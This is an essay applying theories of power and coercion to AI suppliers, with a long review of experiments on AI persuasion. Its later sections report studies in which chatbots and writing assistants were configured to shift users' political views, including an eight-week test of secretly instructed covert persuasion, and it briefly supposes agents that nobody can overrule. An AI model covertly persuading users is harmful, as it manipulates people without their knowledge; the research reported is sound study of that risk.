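# Structural power and direct coercion: theories of power applied to AI

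## What is the difference between structural power and coercion?

Structural power is the power to shape the frameworks within which others must choose, without directing a particular choice. Coercion is getting someone to comply by threatening to make them worse off if they refuse, as a mugger does to a passer-by. A central bank exercises structural power when it raises interest rates, because it changes what millions of households can afford without threatening anyone.

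Three British scholars did much to develop the study of power that works without threats. Steven Lukes, a political theorist, described three faces of power: winning open conflicts, controlling the agenda, and shaping what people believe and want. Susan Strange applied the term "structural power" to the world economy. Michael Mann, a historical sociologist, studied how states reach into the societies they govern. Their main works predate modern AI. The magazine Circus Bazaar published Lukes's 2025 preface to his book *Power: A Radical View*. In the preface, he declined to predict how AI would affect power and said only that it favours people with the expertise to use it over people without.

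The distinction matters for AI because hospitals, banks and ministries are coming to rely on systems supplied by a fairly small group of companies and states. Such a supplier may have considerable power over its users without commanding soldiers or making threats. Whether that power amounts to domination, meaning subjection to another's unchecked power, is a separate question, and answering it requires defining the simpler terms first.

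### Dahl's formula

The American political scientist Robert Dahl proposed in *The Concept of Power* (1957) that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B "would not otherwise do". He imagined a man on a street corner who commands every driver to keep to the right. The drivers all do so, but the man has no power over them because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman who directs traffic off its usual route does have power over the drivers, because they would otherwise have gone straight ahead.

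Dahl turned the idea into a subtraction. Let x be something B might do and w something A might do to bring it about. The amount of A's power, which he labelled M, is then:

M = P(B does x, if A does w) − P(B does x, if A does not do w)

Dahl's example was a student, Jones, who has about a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request doesn't change that chance, so M is zero. When the teacher threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in 100, and M is 0.98. Dahl also separated the base of power (here the right to fail Jones) from its means (the threat) and its scope (only Jones's holiday reading).

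Dahl pointed out that his measure, M, does not depend on what A intends, so it can include effects nobody planned. He also thought there was no satisfying way to combine the size of the effect, the number of people affected and the range of conduct into one scale. For example, he could get ten students to take an exam on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. He thought any answer about whether he or the police had more power would be arbitrary. The same difficulty arises in comparing a company that nudges the choices of a whole population with a government that fully controls a few thousand people.

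In his preface, Lukes treats power over others as a capacity to secure their compliance, one that its holder may have without deliberately exercising it. This usefully amends Dahl's examples, in which someone always acts.

### Force, coercion, inducement and persuasion

The philosopher Robert Noggle (2021) observes in *Manipulation in Politics* that the formula covers physical force, coercion, manipulation and rational persuasion, although it matters a lot which of them a government uses.

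Force means physically making or preventing an outcome, leaving the other party no choice. The philosopher J. R. Lucas, whose definition appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, says force is used when something happens to a man however hard he resists. Coercion requires the victim to make a decision. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz (1963) make the same distinction: a person threatened with a gun still chooses what to do, but once the gun is fired, the shooter has made the choice. They also argue that carrying out a threat admits defeat, since the threat was supposed to make that unnecessary. When President Truman dismissed General MacArthur in 1951, for example, he conceded that he could not get MacArthur to comply.

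(Usage varies. Bachrach and Baratz call threat-based compliance simply "power", and some legal writers treat imprisonment as the standard case of coercion. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener, in *Coercion*, accommodates both camps by distinguishing physical from volitional coercion. "Coercion" here means the volitional kind.)

A threat works only under certain conditions, which Bachrach and Baratz illustrate with an armed sentry who shouts "halt". The person must understand the demand, regard the penalty as a loss, prefer obeying to suffering that loss, and believe the sentry will shoot. Someone who halts may still not be responding to the threat, since a trained soldier who obeys sentries on principle would also stop for an unarmed one.

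Inducement is getting someone to comply by offering to make them better off if they do. Persuasion gives someone reasons to weigh without changing their options or payoffs. Manipulation is harder to classify, and Noggle thinks the word covers two different tactics. He borrows a case in which a psychiatric clinic refuses to admit a man called Smith. Smith climbs a water tower, the police talk him down, and the clinic then has to take him. Smith misled the police about his state of mind. The admitting officer knew what Smith was doing, but Smith had changed the officer's situation so that admission was the only sensible choice. This second tactic comes close to structural power, though Smith wanted a single decision from a particular person.

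### The baseline problem

The line between coercion and inducement is hard to draw when applied to a supplier. Most later philosophers start from the analysis of coercion that the American philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Simplified, it holds that P coerces Q out of doing something when P, aiming to stop Q, credibly tells Q that doing it will bring a consequence that makes it less attractive than holding back, and Q holds back partly to avoid that consequence.

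Ordinary offers have the same form as threats. "I will supply you if and only if you pay" attaches an unwelcome consequence to not paying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a robber and a drug company might both propose "your money or your life", and the drug company's proposal may save the patient. The difference depends on a baseline, which is the position Q would have been in without the proposal. Refusing a threat would leave Q below that baseline, while refusing an offer would not.

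Nozick set the baseline at the normal or expected course of events, but "expected" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. He imagined an owner who beats his slave every morning and one day promises to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens but a threat compared with what ought to happen, and nearly everyone feels it is a threat. In Nozick's second case, a dealer who has always sold an addict his dose for $20 now insists on a disagreeable chore as well. Nozick thought the new demand was a threat because the addict had come to count on the old terms, even though morally the dealer should be supplying nothing. His solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers when the two differ. This is awkward as a general rule, because customers would prefer free electricity, yet few would say that a utility coerces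 them when it threatens to cut off those who do not pay.

Many philosophers think that whether "pay or I stop supplying you" is a threat depends on what the buyer had a right to. Garnett (2018) illustrates this with two cases in *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad*. A private pharmacist asks a reasonable $50 for a medicine the customer urgently needs. A publicly funded pharmacist, whose job is to dispense it free, demands a $50 kickback. The customer faces the same choice in both cases, but only the second pharmacist seems to coerce, and the only relevant difference is that the second customer was entitled to the medicine for free.

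David Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, objected that this reverses the proper order. People care whether a bargain is coercive because coercion takes away freedom, and they hope the answer will help them judge whether the bargain is just. It can't help if they must first settle who has a right to what. Zimmerman preferred to ask what the weaker party could have had if the stronger one had not interfered. Suppose an employer offers starvation wages to a destitute man on an island, and also prevents anyone from building a boat. The wages are better than destitution, so they are an offer, but in Zimmerman's view a coercive one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests the disagreement may be partly verbal, because whatever coercion there is seems to lie in preventing people from building boats.

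Harry Frankfurt, another American philosopher, looked at how much one party depends on the other. A 2026 course handout, *Coercion: Frankfurt*, explains that in his account, refusing someone a benefit takes on the character of a threat when the recipient cannot readily get it elsewhere, needs it to avoid serious harm, and is asked for something unfair or improper in return. If the mugger's victim owns magic boots that carry him instantly away, the mugger does not have him in his power. Economists would call the boots an outside option, the best alternative a party has if the relationship ends.

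For AI suppliers I would expect the moral baseline to give unstable answers, because customers' entitlements to a model are often unsettled.

A hospital that cannot operate without a supplier's model is equally dependent whichever baseline we use to judge coercion. This is a good reason to want another concept besides coercion.

### One hospital, from soldiers to software

Suppose a hospital's doctors rely on an AI model to read scans and suggest treatments. If soldiers carry off the hospital's servers, they are using force, because the staff's wishes make no difference. Taking the servers can stop the hospital from using the model, but it cannot make a surgeon operate. To do that, the soldiers would have to threaten someone.

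Suppose instead that the company that supplies the model tells the hospital to hand over its patient records or lose access on Friday. If the contract has two years to run, this is a threat on either of Nozick's baselines, and if the hospital gives in, the company has coerced it. If the contract has expired and the company asks the going price for a new one, the proposal looks like an offer. If the company spent the previous years preventing the hospital from moving its data to a rival, the case resembles Zimmerman's island. A company that announces it will close unless revenue improves may be giving a warning, which on Nozick's view, as the handout *Coercion: Nozick* (2026) explains, comes from someone who would act the same way regardless and speaks up only to inform. And if the hospital can switch to an equally good model over a weekend, it can ignore the company's demand, as in Frankfurt's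 example of the magic boots.

In a third version, the company changes its terms for every customer at once. It retires an old version of the model, raises prices and requires a new format for medical records. Perhaps nobody at the company thought about this hospital, but the hospital still has to retrain its staff, find money for the higher prices and rebuild its records. This is structural power, because the company has changed the conditions under which the hospital works. Terms that apply to everyone can still be coercive, as a criminal law is when it threatens penalties to stop particular conduct. If the new terms cut off any hospital that criticises the company, they are coercive too.

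Finally, the software can affect treatment through what it displays, even if the supplier's terms stay the same. It shows a ranked list of treatments for each patient, and busy doctors rarely look beyond it, so a treatment missing from the list is rarely prescribed. No one has made a demand, and any doctor is free to prescribe something else if she thinks of it. Dahl's subtraction can still detect the effect. If doctors choose a drug for 60 per cent of comparable patients when it is on the list and for 20 per cent when it is not, M is 0.4. The second figure is hard to get, because once every hospital uses the same software there may be no doctors left who work without it. The supplier may have arranged the list to sell a drug, which would be manipulation, or the ranking may simply reflect the training data. In both cases the supplier can change what doctors consider by changing the product.

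Coercion involves a demand that B can recognise and can refuse by accepting a penalty. Structural power determines which options B has, or notices, before anyone makes a demand. The same company can hold both kinds of power. The hospital became dependent through ordinary purchases, and that dependence would make a later threat to cut it off credible. In Dahl's terms, structural power can serve as the base for coercion.

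### Who supplies AI

The hospital's supplier has suppliers of its own. Nvidia designs many of the chips that train and run AI models, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet put these chips into data centres and rent out the computing capacity, or "compute". Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use compute to build frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, and sell access to hospitals and other users. Alphabet both rents out compute and develops frontier models. States have power over the whole chain because they can license or forbid the sale of its parts. In *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, Srivastava and Bullock (2024) count American export controls on semiconductors as an exercise of structural power against China, and quote a French government commission that feared "one-way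 dependence on other countries". A user's outside options include other developers and open-weight models. The trained parameters of open-weight models are public, so others can run them without the developer, but they still need chips to do so.

### The offense-defense balance

Discussions of whether a leading state could use AI to dominate others often focus on the offense-defense balance, meaning whether a technology favours attackers or defenders. It can be expressed as the amount an attacker must spend to overcome a defender who has spent a given amount. Thick castle walls raised that amount, and siege cannon lowered it. It is not obvious which side AI will favour. Srivastava and Bullock, for instance, expect it to strengthen both offensive and defensive tools in cyberspace. A state with a modest lead might disarm its rivals if attack gains more, while weaker states could hold out against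 a much stronger one if defence does.

All of this assumes that the leader has to get past others' defences. A state or company whose products others already depend on can cut off supply instead. Missile defences and well-guarded networks will not help a hospital that has lost access to its AI model, or a country that can no longer buy chips. If AI leaders could become dominant this way, the offense-defense balance would matter less, because they would not need to attack anyone. It would still matter if a government facing permanent dependence decided to seize a data centre or bomb a chip factory, because the relative difficulty of attack and defence would help determine whether it succeeded.

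## How can power work when nobody is threatened?

A supplier can often get its way without cutting anyone off. Customers and governments may drop a plan because they expect the supplier to object, or the plan may never occur to them. Steven Lukes tried to explain both outcomes in a 1974 essay, reprinted in *Power* (2005) with two chapters that revise it. He arrived at his three faces of power by criticising how American political scientists had studied a few cities, so his argument is easiest to follow through those studies.

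### Counting wins in New Haven

In the 1950s the sociologist C. Wright Mills argued that a small elite ran the United States, and Floyd Hunter made a similar argument about a city of half a million people. Robert Dahl objected that neither had examined a series of actual decisions. He argued that to show that an elite rules, a researcher must identify its members, find important decisions on which they disagreed with other groups, and show that the elite regularly won.

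Dahl studied decisions in New Haven, Connecticut, about urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. For each decision he recorded who had proposed the option that passed, who had vetoed someone else's proposal, and whose proposals had failed. He treated the people with the largest share of successes as the most influential. These people differed from subject to subject, so Dahl concluded that New Haven had no single ruling elite. He also thought that politicians respected voters' wishes because they were anticipating the next election, and that almost any dissatisfied group could find someone to speak for it.

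Lukes's first face of power is success in an open conflict, and he agreed that Dahl's method could detect it. But he objected that Dahl had looked only at disputes that reached a decision and had never examined groups' failed attempts to get a hearing. A politician who anticipates voters' anger at the next election can also anticipate a large employer's anger, and decide not to introduce a proposal.

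### Keeping a question off the agenda

Bachrach and Baratz used the term "nondecision-making" for what Dahl missed. In this second face of power, people who benefit from existing arrangements can confine politics to "safe" questions by influencing a community's values, myths and procedures. The idea owes much to the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who observed that every political organisation is set up to handle some conflicts and shut out others, which he called the "mobilization of bias". A demand may be stifled before anyone voices it, fail to reach the committee that could act on it, or win the vote but have no effect when officials carry it out.

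In a later book the two applied the idea to Baltimore. As Lukes summarises it, the mayor and business leaders deflected the demands of Black residents with certain appointments and task forces on poverty. Black residents eventually gained access to the city's politics through open struggle, including riots. Lukes criticised the study for describing the decisions of individual leaders while giving little account of the institutions that had long kept Black residents from even trying to take part.

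Dahl's allies objected to the whole approach. Nelson Polsby pointed out that an infinite number of things fail to happen in any city, and an outsider who picks out the important ones will probably pick those that suit his theory. Under this pressure, Bachrach and Baratz conceded that a researcher must find a grievance, even one that people voice only in private, and must otherwise presume that everyone is content. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975), an article in the *American Political Science Review*, added that Bachrach and Baratz had failed to separate covert control from the general bias of a system. The distinction matters to anyone who wants to hold a company to account, because an executive can quietly kill a proposal, but a committee's ordinary procedures can also stop it without anyone intervening.

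### When there is no grievance to find

Lukes thought that Bachrach and Baratz had conceded too much by looking for power only where someone has a grievance. A can exercise power over B by making him do something he doesn't want to do, but also by influencing what he wants. If A succeeds in the second way, B has no grievance, and a researcher who looks for one will miss A's power. This is Lukes's third face of power. People may accept their position because they cannot imagine another, because they think it natural, or because they believe it is good for them. Lukes had ordinary means of influence in mind: control of information, the mass media and the upbringing of children.

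To show that this has happened, an investigator has to establish that B would have thought or acted differently without A, and identify the mechanism by which A prevented it. The first requirement is the comparison in Dahl's formula, M. In an open conflict, the investigator can make this comparison using what B has publicly said he wants. In other cases, the investigator has to find other evidence.

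Lukes also noticed a case where the subtraction gives the wrong answer. Suppose ministers are 90 per cent likely to drop a proposed rule if they expect either of two AI developers to object, and 10 per cent likely to drop it if they expect neither to. In fact they expect both to object. Removing one developer leaves the probability at 0.9, so M is zero for each of them. Removing both lowers it to 0.1, so M for the pair is 0.8. Lukes would say that each developer still exercised power in an "operative" sense, because its influence was enough to produce the result. When a few similar companies supply a whole market, testing them one at a time could therefore suggest that none of them has any power.

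### The steel company that kept quiet

The study Lukes relies on most is *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), in which the political scientist Matthew Crenson asked why some American cities took so long to discuss their dirty air. He compared Gary and East Chicago, two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana with similar populations and equally bad pollution. East Chicago passed pollution controls in 1949, but Gary did not do so until 1962.

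US Steel had built Gary and dominated it, whereas East Chicago had several steel companies. Crenson argued that people in Gary avoided the subject of pollution for years because of how they expected US Steel to react. The company seldom intervened. One campaigner remembered that its executives would nod sympathetically, agree that pollution was terrible, and do nothing to help or hinder. He thought an open fight might have accomplished something. The prospect of state or federal action eventually helped put pollution on the agenda. Even then, according to Crenson, US Steel influenced the contents of the ordinance without acting on it.

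Crenson then analysed interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Pollution was less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power, and also where industry stayed silent about it. Strong party organisations tended to keep pollution off the agenda, because clean air benefits everyone a little and gives a party few favours to hand out. This pattern reversed where industry had a strong reputation for power. Cities preoccupied with business development tended to ignore their dirty air.

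The two-city comparison is unusually neat, but it cannot isolate the effect of the company's reputation. Gary also had a strong party machine, which East Chicago lacked when it passed its controls, and Crenson's wider survey suggests that such a machine can matter. The evidence from the 51 cities helps, but it shows only that reputation and silence are correlated.

Gary's steelworkers may have known the air was polluted and preferred to keep their jobs. Lukes admitted in 1974 that his reading assumed cleaner air would not mean unemployment. In 2005 he suggested that the workers' real interest was to have both clean air and jobs, which would have required national pollution controls so that no town lost out by acting alone. On this account, Gary's dependence on one employer may have done as much to prevent pollution controls as the employer's reputation did. The political scientist Charles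 Lindblom had already made a similar argument about governments that need the confidence of business.

### Silence in a mining valley

In *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), the political sociologist John Gaventa studied another quiet community, the Clear Fork Valley in the coalfields of central Appalachia. A multinational company called the American Association held most of the valley's land and coal, according to the conference paper *Extending Gaventa*. Gaventa wanted to know why people there so often put up with such inequality.

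Gaventa began his history with the industrial takeover that turned the area into a company valley, then followed the rise and defeat of union protest between 1929 and 1933. He also studied local elections in his own time, including the subjects that never became election issues, and a reform movement inside the miners' union. A long history, unlike a single survey, can show whether people rebelled when they had the chance and fell quiet after a defeat. If they did, their later quiet is poor evidence that they were content.

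Gaventa traced the valley's quiescence partly to the third face of power. Some people may have believed in the values that justified the company's position, while others may have thought its position unjust but impossible to change. James Scott, a political scientist who disagreed with Gaventa on this point, read Gaventa's book as supporting both explanations.

In a 2019 article revisiting his study of the valley, Gaventa argued that commentators who explained the region's support for Donald Trump by cultural stereotypes were overlooking widespread rural resistance, past and present. That resistance is a reason to doubt that the study shows the poor can be talked into anything.

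### Who decides what people really want?

Lukes's critics have repeatedly asked what entitles a professor to tell people who say they are satisfied that their real interests lie elsewhere. Polsby feared that a theory of real interests could never be proved wrong, because its defenders could dismiss any contrary evidence as "false class consciousness". The political scientist Colin Hay complained of an academic looking down from an ivory tower on people he takes for dupes.

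Lukes answered in 1974 that B must be the judge, but must choose with some independence from A. He proposed looking at what people do when control slackens or they get a chance to escape. In India, for example, large numbers of Untouchables converted at various times to Islam, Christianity or Buddhism, which proclaimed that people were equal. This suggests that they had accepted caste less than wholeheartedly, although outsiders have often supposed that Indians at the bottom of the system accepted their rank.

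The sociologist Ted Benton objected that the observer still decides which imaginary conditions count as independent, and cannot know whether some third party, C, is influencing B once A has stepped back. He also doubted that a person brought up in a completely different society would be the same person.

By 2005, Lukes no longer thought there was one correct list of anybody's real interests. He argued that what counts as a real interest depends on what the investigator is trying to explain, and that the investigator has to defend the choice. He kept the phrase "false consciousness" but used it to mean the result of a power to mislead, for instance through censorship or by presenting an arrangement as natural when people could change it.

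His best evidence here comes from the economist Amartya Sen. In 1944, a year after the Bengal famine, a health survey questioned widows and widowers. The widows were significantly worse off in health and nutrition, yet 2.5 per cent of them described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with 48.5 per cent of the widowers. We can see that something had distorted the widows' reports without relying on a theory of class interests.

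The survey does not, however, show who or what did so. The philosopher Jon Elster thought that people often adjust their desires to what they can get, like the fox who decides that the grapes are sour. He also thought that rulers could not plausibly produce such resignation on purpose. Lukes replied that power need not be deliberate. That is reasonable, but an investigator must still find the mechanism, which is the second of Lukes's own requirements.

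### Acting a part

James Scott doubted that there was much to explain. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990) he argued that subordinate people mostly pretend to be deferential. Slaves, serfs and peasants flatter their masters in public because it is prudent, and say what they think in the slave quarters, the tavern or the village. Scott illustrated this with an Ethiopian proverb about a wise peasant who bows deeply when the great lord passes, and silently farts. He also collected the jokes, rumours, songs and folktales in which subordinates mocked the people above them. Historians who rely on public records miss this mockery and see only the deference.

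Scott's evidence is a strong reason not to assume that people who comply also agree. A hospital may praise its AI supplier in a press release while many of its doctors complain about the software in private. But Scott drew most of his cases from openly brutal societies, and he remarked that coercion almost inoculates people against complying willingly, since the threat is reason enough to obey. Lukes used this remark against him. If threats make people less likely to believe in what they are doing, genuine acceptance should be more common where threats are rare. Most people use AI under those conditions. Lukes also saw no need to choose between hidden resentment and genuine acceptance as explanations, because the same person can resent one part of an arrangement and sincerely believe in another.

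### Power that nobody uses

Lukes came to regard his original definition of power as a mistake. In his 1974 essay, he had written that A exercises power over B when A affects B in a way that goes against B's interests. By 2005 he thought power was a capacity that its holder might never use, or might use to benefit others. He now saw domination as only one kind of power, though he had earlier treated it as the whole subject.

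The change rules out two common shortcuts for measuring power, counting victories and counting resources. The most powerful party may have no need to fight, so it may have few victories to count. Resources can also mislead, since the United States had far more weapons than its opponents in Vietnam and still could not get its way. Likewise, a company's share of the world's AI chips is a clue to its power but does not measure what the company could get others to do.

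Some of the power in Lukes's revised account requires no action. Journalists under an authoritarian government censor themselves because they can guess what would happen otherwise. They may guess wrong and censor themselves out of an unfounded fear. In the 2025 preface published by Circus Bazaar, Lukes adds that people who at first only avoid forbidden subjects may come to believe that the subjects should be off limits. He also describes a newer way of controlling an agenda. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, recommended flooding the media with so much material that opponents could not concentrate on any of it. Questions can still enter politics, but few people have the attention to pursue them.

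Lukes ties power to responsibility to limit the idea of unintended and unused power, which could otherwise seem to include almost any influence. He attributes power to people, or to organisations such as companies and states, only if they could have acted differently and could have found out what they were doing. A drug company that sells a dangerous medicine has exercised power over its customers even if its managers did not know of the danger, because they could have tested for it. Cigarette companies did not exercise this power over smokers before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful.

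Under Lukes's test, the supplier of the hospital's treatment-ranking software has exercised power if it could have checked which treatments were disappearing from the list but did not. This holds even if the supplier never meant to discourage a particular drug.

Lukes refuses to say that a structure has power, because a structure cannot choose. In his view, a company or government has power if it can change the structure and could have changed it differently.

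### Expected reactions in AI policy

Suppose a government considers requiring developers to submit frontier models for testing before release. If the leading developer campaigns against the bill and parliament rejects it, this would count as a win for the company under Dahl's method. But perhaps nobody drafts the bill, because officials assume that the developer would respond by keeping its next model out of the country. The developer would then have got what it wanted, much as US Steel did in Gary, even if no one at the company had contacted the government.

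Officials might have shelved the tests because they thought them a bad idea, so it would be hard to prove that the developer's reputation kept testing off the agenda. Following Crenson's approach, a researcher could look for a second country with similar politics and similar worries about AI, but with several competing suppliers, and see whether testing reached the agenda there sooner. Early drafts and interviews could show whether officials had discussed the company's likely response. If the developer would have accepted the tests, its reputation gave it influence that it did not intend to use.

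Leading states can benefit from the same kind of caution in other governments. A government that needs American chips might turn down a partnership with a Chinese company because it expects Washington to refuse an export licence. The distinction between structural power and coercion is less clear here, because Washington has used its licensing system before and the other government may be responding to a threat that nobody needs to repeat. Lukes observes that this kind of inactive power is often left over from earlier coercion.

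The legal scholar Hin-Yan Liu has tried to fit AI into Lukes's scheme more directly. *The Power Structure of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) distinguishes three levels of power:

- power over individuals and groups in everyday life, where AI may displace some of their decisions
- power over the direction in which a society develops, and so over its rights, values and aspirations
- power that involves threats to humanity's existence

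The hospital's ranked list is an example from everyday life. A country that rebuilds its schools, courts and clinics around one supplier's models gives that supplier influence over its direction, because each later choice has to fit the earlier ones.

Liu's levels match Lukes's faces only roughly, as Liu acknowledges. The faces are different ways of getting compliance, whereas the levels differ mainly in how much is at stake. A catastrophe that killed everyone, for example, would not be a case of people coming to want what suits the powerful. Liu comes closer to Lukes with a separate worry, that AI tends to make people feel inferior and erodes their means of checking power. Someone who believes that a machine always knows better has no grievance when it overrules her. Whether AI can change beliefs on the necessary scale is a question for experiments on persuasion.

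### Can an AI system hold power?

Lukes declined to forecast AI's effect on power because he thought nobody could speak with confidence about changes still under way. But in the preface published by Circus Bazaar, he attributes power to human agents, alone or in groups, and not to machines or algorithms.

He draws on *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), an article in *Science* by the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans. They compare large models with print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered, and argue that it is a mistake to think of the models as intelligent agents. A market price condenses many facts about supply and demand into one number that buyers can act on, and a large model does something similar with text. Someone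 who asks a chatbot to help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants, and with the workers who rated the model's answers during training.

According to Farrell and colleagues, intelligent agents can do several things that large models cannot. People and other animals perceive a changing world and act on it. They form new ideas of how it works, revise them as evidence comes in, and set themselves new goals. Large models have no conception of truth or falsity and only "sample and generate text and images". Farrell and colleagues accept that some artificial system might one day have these abilities, but deny that more data and computing power would give them to large models.

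Part of this argument is out of date. Farrell and colleagues are still right that large models draw on an enormous store of human work, but that does not make them incapable of acting. By late 2026 developers had turned these models into agents that operate computers, test their own work and change their approach when a test fails, which means they revise their picture of a problem in response to evidence. Such agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Whether agents set their own goals is less clear-cut, because people usually assign the overall task while the agent sets many of the smaller goals along the way.

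Lukes also argues that only human beings can stand back from custom and judge for themselves what is moral. This argument does not depend on what the models could do in early 2025, but it is hard to know how to test a machine for this ability. In any case, a company has no moral judgment apart from that of the people in it, and Lukes still attributes power to companies, because their members could have organised themselves to act differently.

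The same reasoning covers most of what AI agents now do. If an insurer's agent rejects a hospital's claim for payment, the power belongs to the insurer, which chose to use the agent and can overrule it. Who holds the power would be less obvious if nobody could overrule the agent. Such an agent might control something people needed, pursue aims that no person had given it, and cause officials to abandon plans because they feared its response. Lukes could argue that the agent had no power because it was not morally responsible, but he would then have to say that the officials were giving in to something that had no power over them. That is hard to reconcile with his own account of power as a capacity to secure compliance.

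For leading AI companies and states, the problem is usually more ordinary because identifiable people decide which models to build, who may use them and on what terms. Farrell and colleagues themselves warn that a few owners control the models, and that this may help them keep the gains at other people's expense.

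## Can AI shape beliefs enough to count as power?

The owner of a popular chatbot can change what it tells millions of people. If those people then come to believe or want what suits the owner, the owner has power of the kind in Lukes's third face. To establish this, researchers would have to show four things:

- AI changes what people believe
- the change lasts
- the change favours whoever controls the AI system
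- people do not notice the influence, or cannot easily avoid it

The last condition separates this kind of power from ordinary campaigning. Political parties pay for advertisements that win over a few voters, but voters know what the advertisements are for and also hear from the other side.

### Conversations with a persuasive chatbot

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. The models had instructions to argue for a particular position, and the statements covered 707 issues. The researchers measured the effect by comparing participants' final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive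 conversation.

In an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by nearly 12 points, while the other models moved it by between 8.6 and 10.5. Models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with facts and evidence. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. The most persuasive set-ups were also less accurate. When the researchers told the March version of GPT-4o to use information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to explain the persuasion, though, because a model instructed to make up facts was no more persuasive. The researchers estimated that a system combining all the effective methods would move opinion by about 16 points, and by 26 among people who initially disagreed.

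Opinions about candidates are harder to change. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, describe an experiment before the 2024 presidential election in which Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a model arguing for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the model's candidate rose by 2 or 3 points out of 100. David Rand, one of Lin's co-authors, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements. A similar experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs produced shifts of more than 10 points. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour as well as on attitudes.

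The condition that AI can change beliefs is therefore met, at least when people discuss the subject with it. The condition that the change lasts is only partly met. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants after a month and found that between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's original effect remained. In Lin's experiment, about a third remained. That is a lot for one short conversation, but a month is short compared with how long the influence of upbringing and mass media, which Lukes had in mind, can last.

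These experiments also suggest that persuasive AI isn't limited to leading companies. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open-weight model, generated at least a dozen possible replies at each turn, and used a second model to choose the one most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched or beat an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The human competitors in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) included four world champion debaters. If many groups can build a system that argues this well, a large AI company's advantage is mostly its audience.

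### Suggestions to people who are writing

A writing assistant can influence people's views by suggesting their next few words, which is less noticeable than a chatbot arguing with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them used an assistant that the researchers had configured to favour one side. These participants' posts leaned towards that side, as did their answers to a survey afterwards.

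Mor Naaman, who had worked on that experiment, later ran two more with colleagues, with 2,582 participants and on subjects such as the death penalty. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* reports that attitudes again moved towards the AI's position. The news aggregator Particle.news reports that the shift was about half a point on a five-point scale and occurred even in people who did not accept the suggested text. Participants tended not to notice the bias or the change in their views. The researchers tried warning them before and after the task, but Naaman told Scientific American that "nothing helped".

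*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation, based on interviews with 19 writers and records of 1,291 sessions. Writers often began judging the AI's suggestions before they had worked out their own ideas, and then elaborated on them. They felt in full control because they could always edit the text. But many people may not edit much. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), researchers asked 1,501 UK adults to edit AI-written paragraphs until each one expressed their political opinions. They changed only 23 per cent of the paragraphs. Some of the unedited paragraphs may already have been accurate, since the AI had worked from the participants' own ratings, notes or drafts.

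Writing assistants come closer than chatbots to Lukes's third face of power, because people adopt a view without realising that anyone has offered them one. But both sets of experiments measured attitudes in a survey after the writing task, so they cannot show whether the new views lasted a week.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In most persuasion experiments, people discuss a subject because researchers pay them to. At home they choose their own assistant, ask it mostly about other things, and hear rival arguments from friends and newspapers. The effect on a whole population therefore depends on how many people the persuasion reaches:

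average effect on all users = share of users reached × average effect on those reached

If a conversation with an AI raises support for a policy by 20 percentage points among the users who take part, but only 1 user in 20 has such a conversation, support among all users rises by 1 point.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared covert and open persuasion by a chatbot. They built the chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of getting used to it, 3,160 people entered the main experiment, which randomly divided them into three groups. For one group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject arose naturally. The second group used the chatbot without these instructions. The third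 also used the ordinary version for eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, roughly ten times as much. In a hypothetical ballot on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have changed the vote by 21 percentage points. The estimated change from covert persuasion was 1 point, too small to distinguish from zero.

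One reason is that the subject rarely came up. Basic income appeared in only 3.4 per cent of the covert group's conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers had added a news story and conversation prompts to get people talking about the economy. But lack of exposure does not explain everything. The secret instructions raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on the people whom the instructions reached, which is still a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark is probably a weak argument, and the chatbot typically spent 54 words on basic income in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in an open one.

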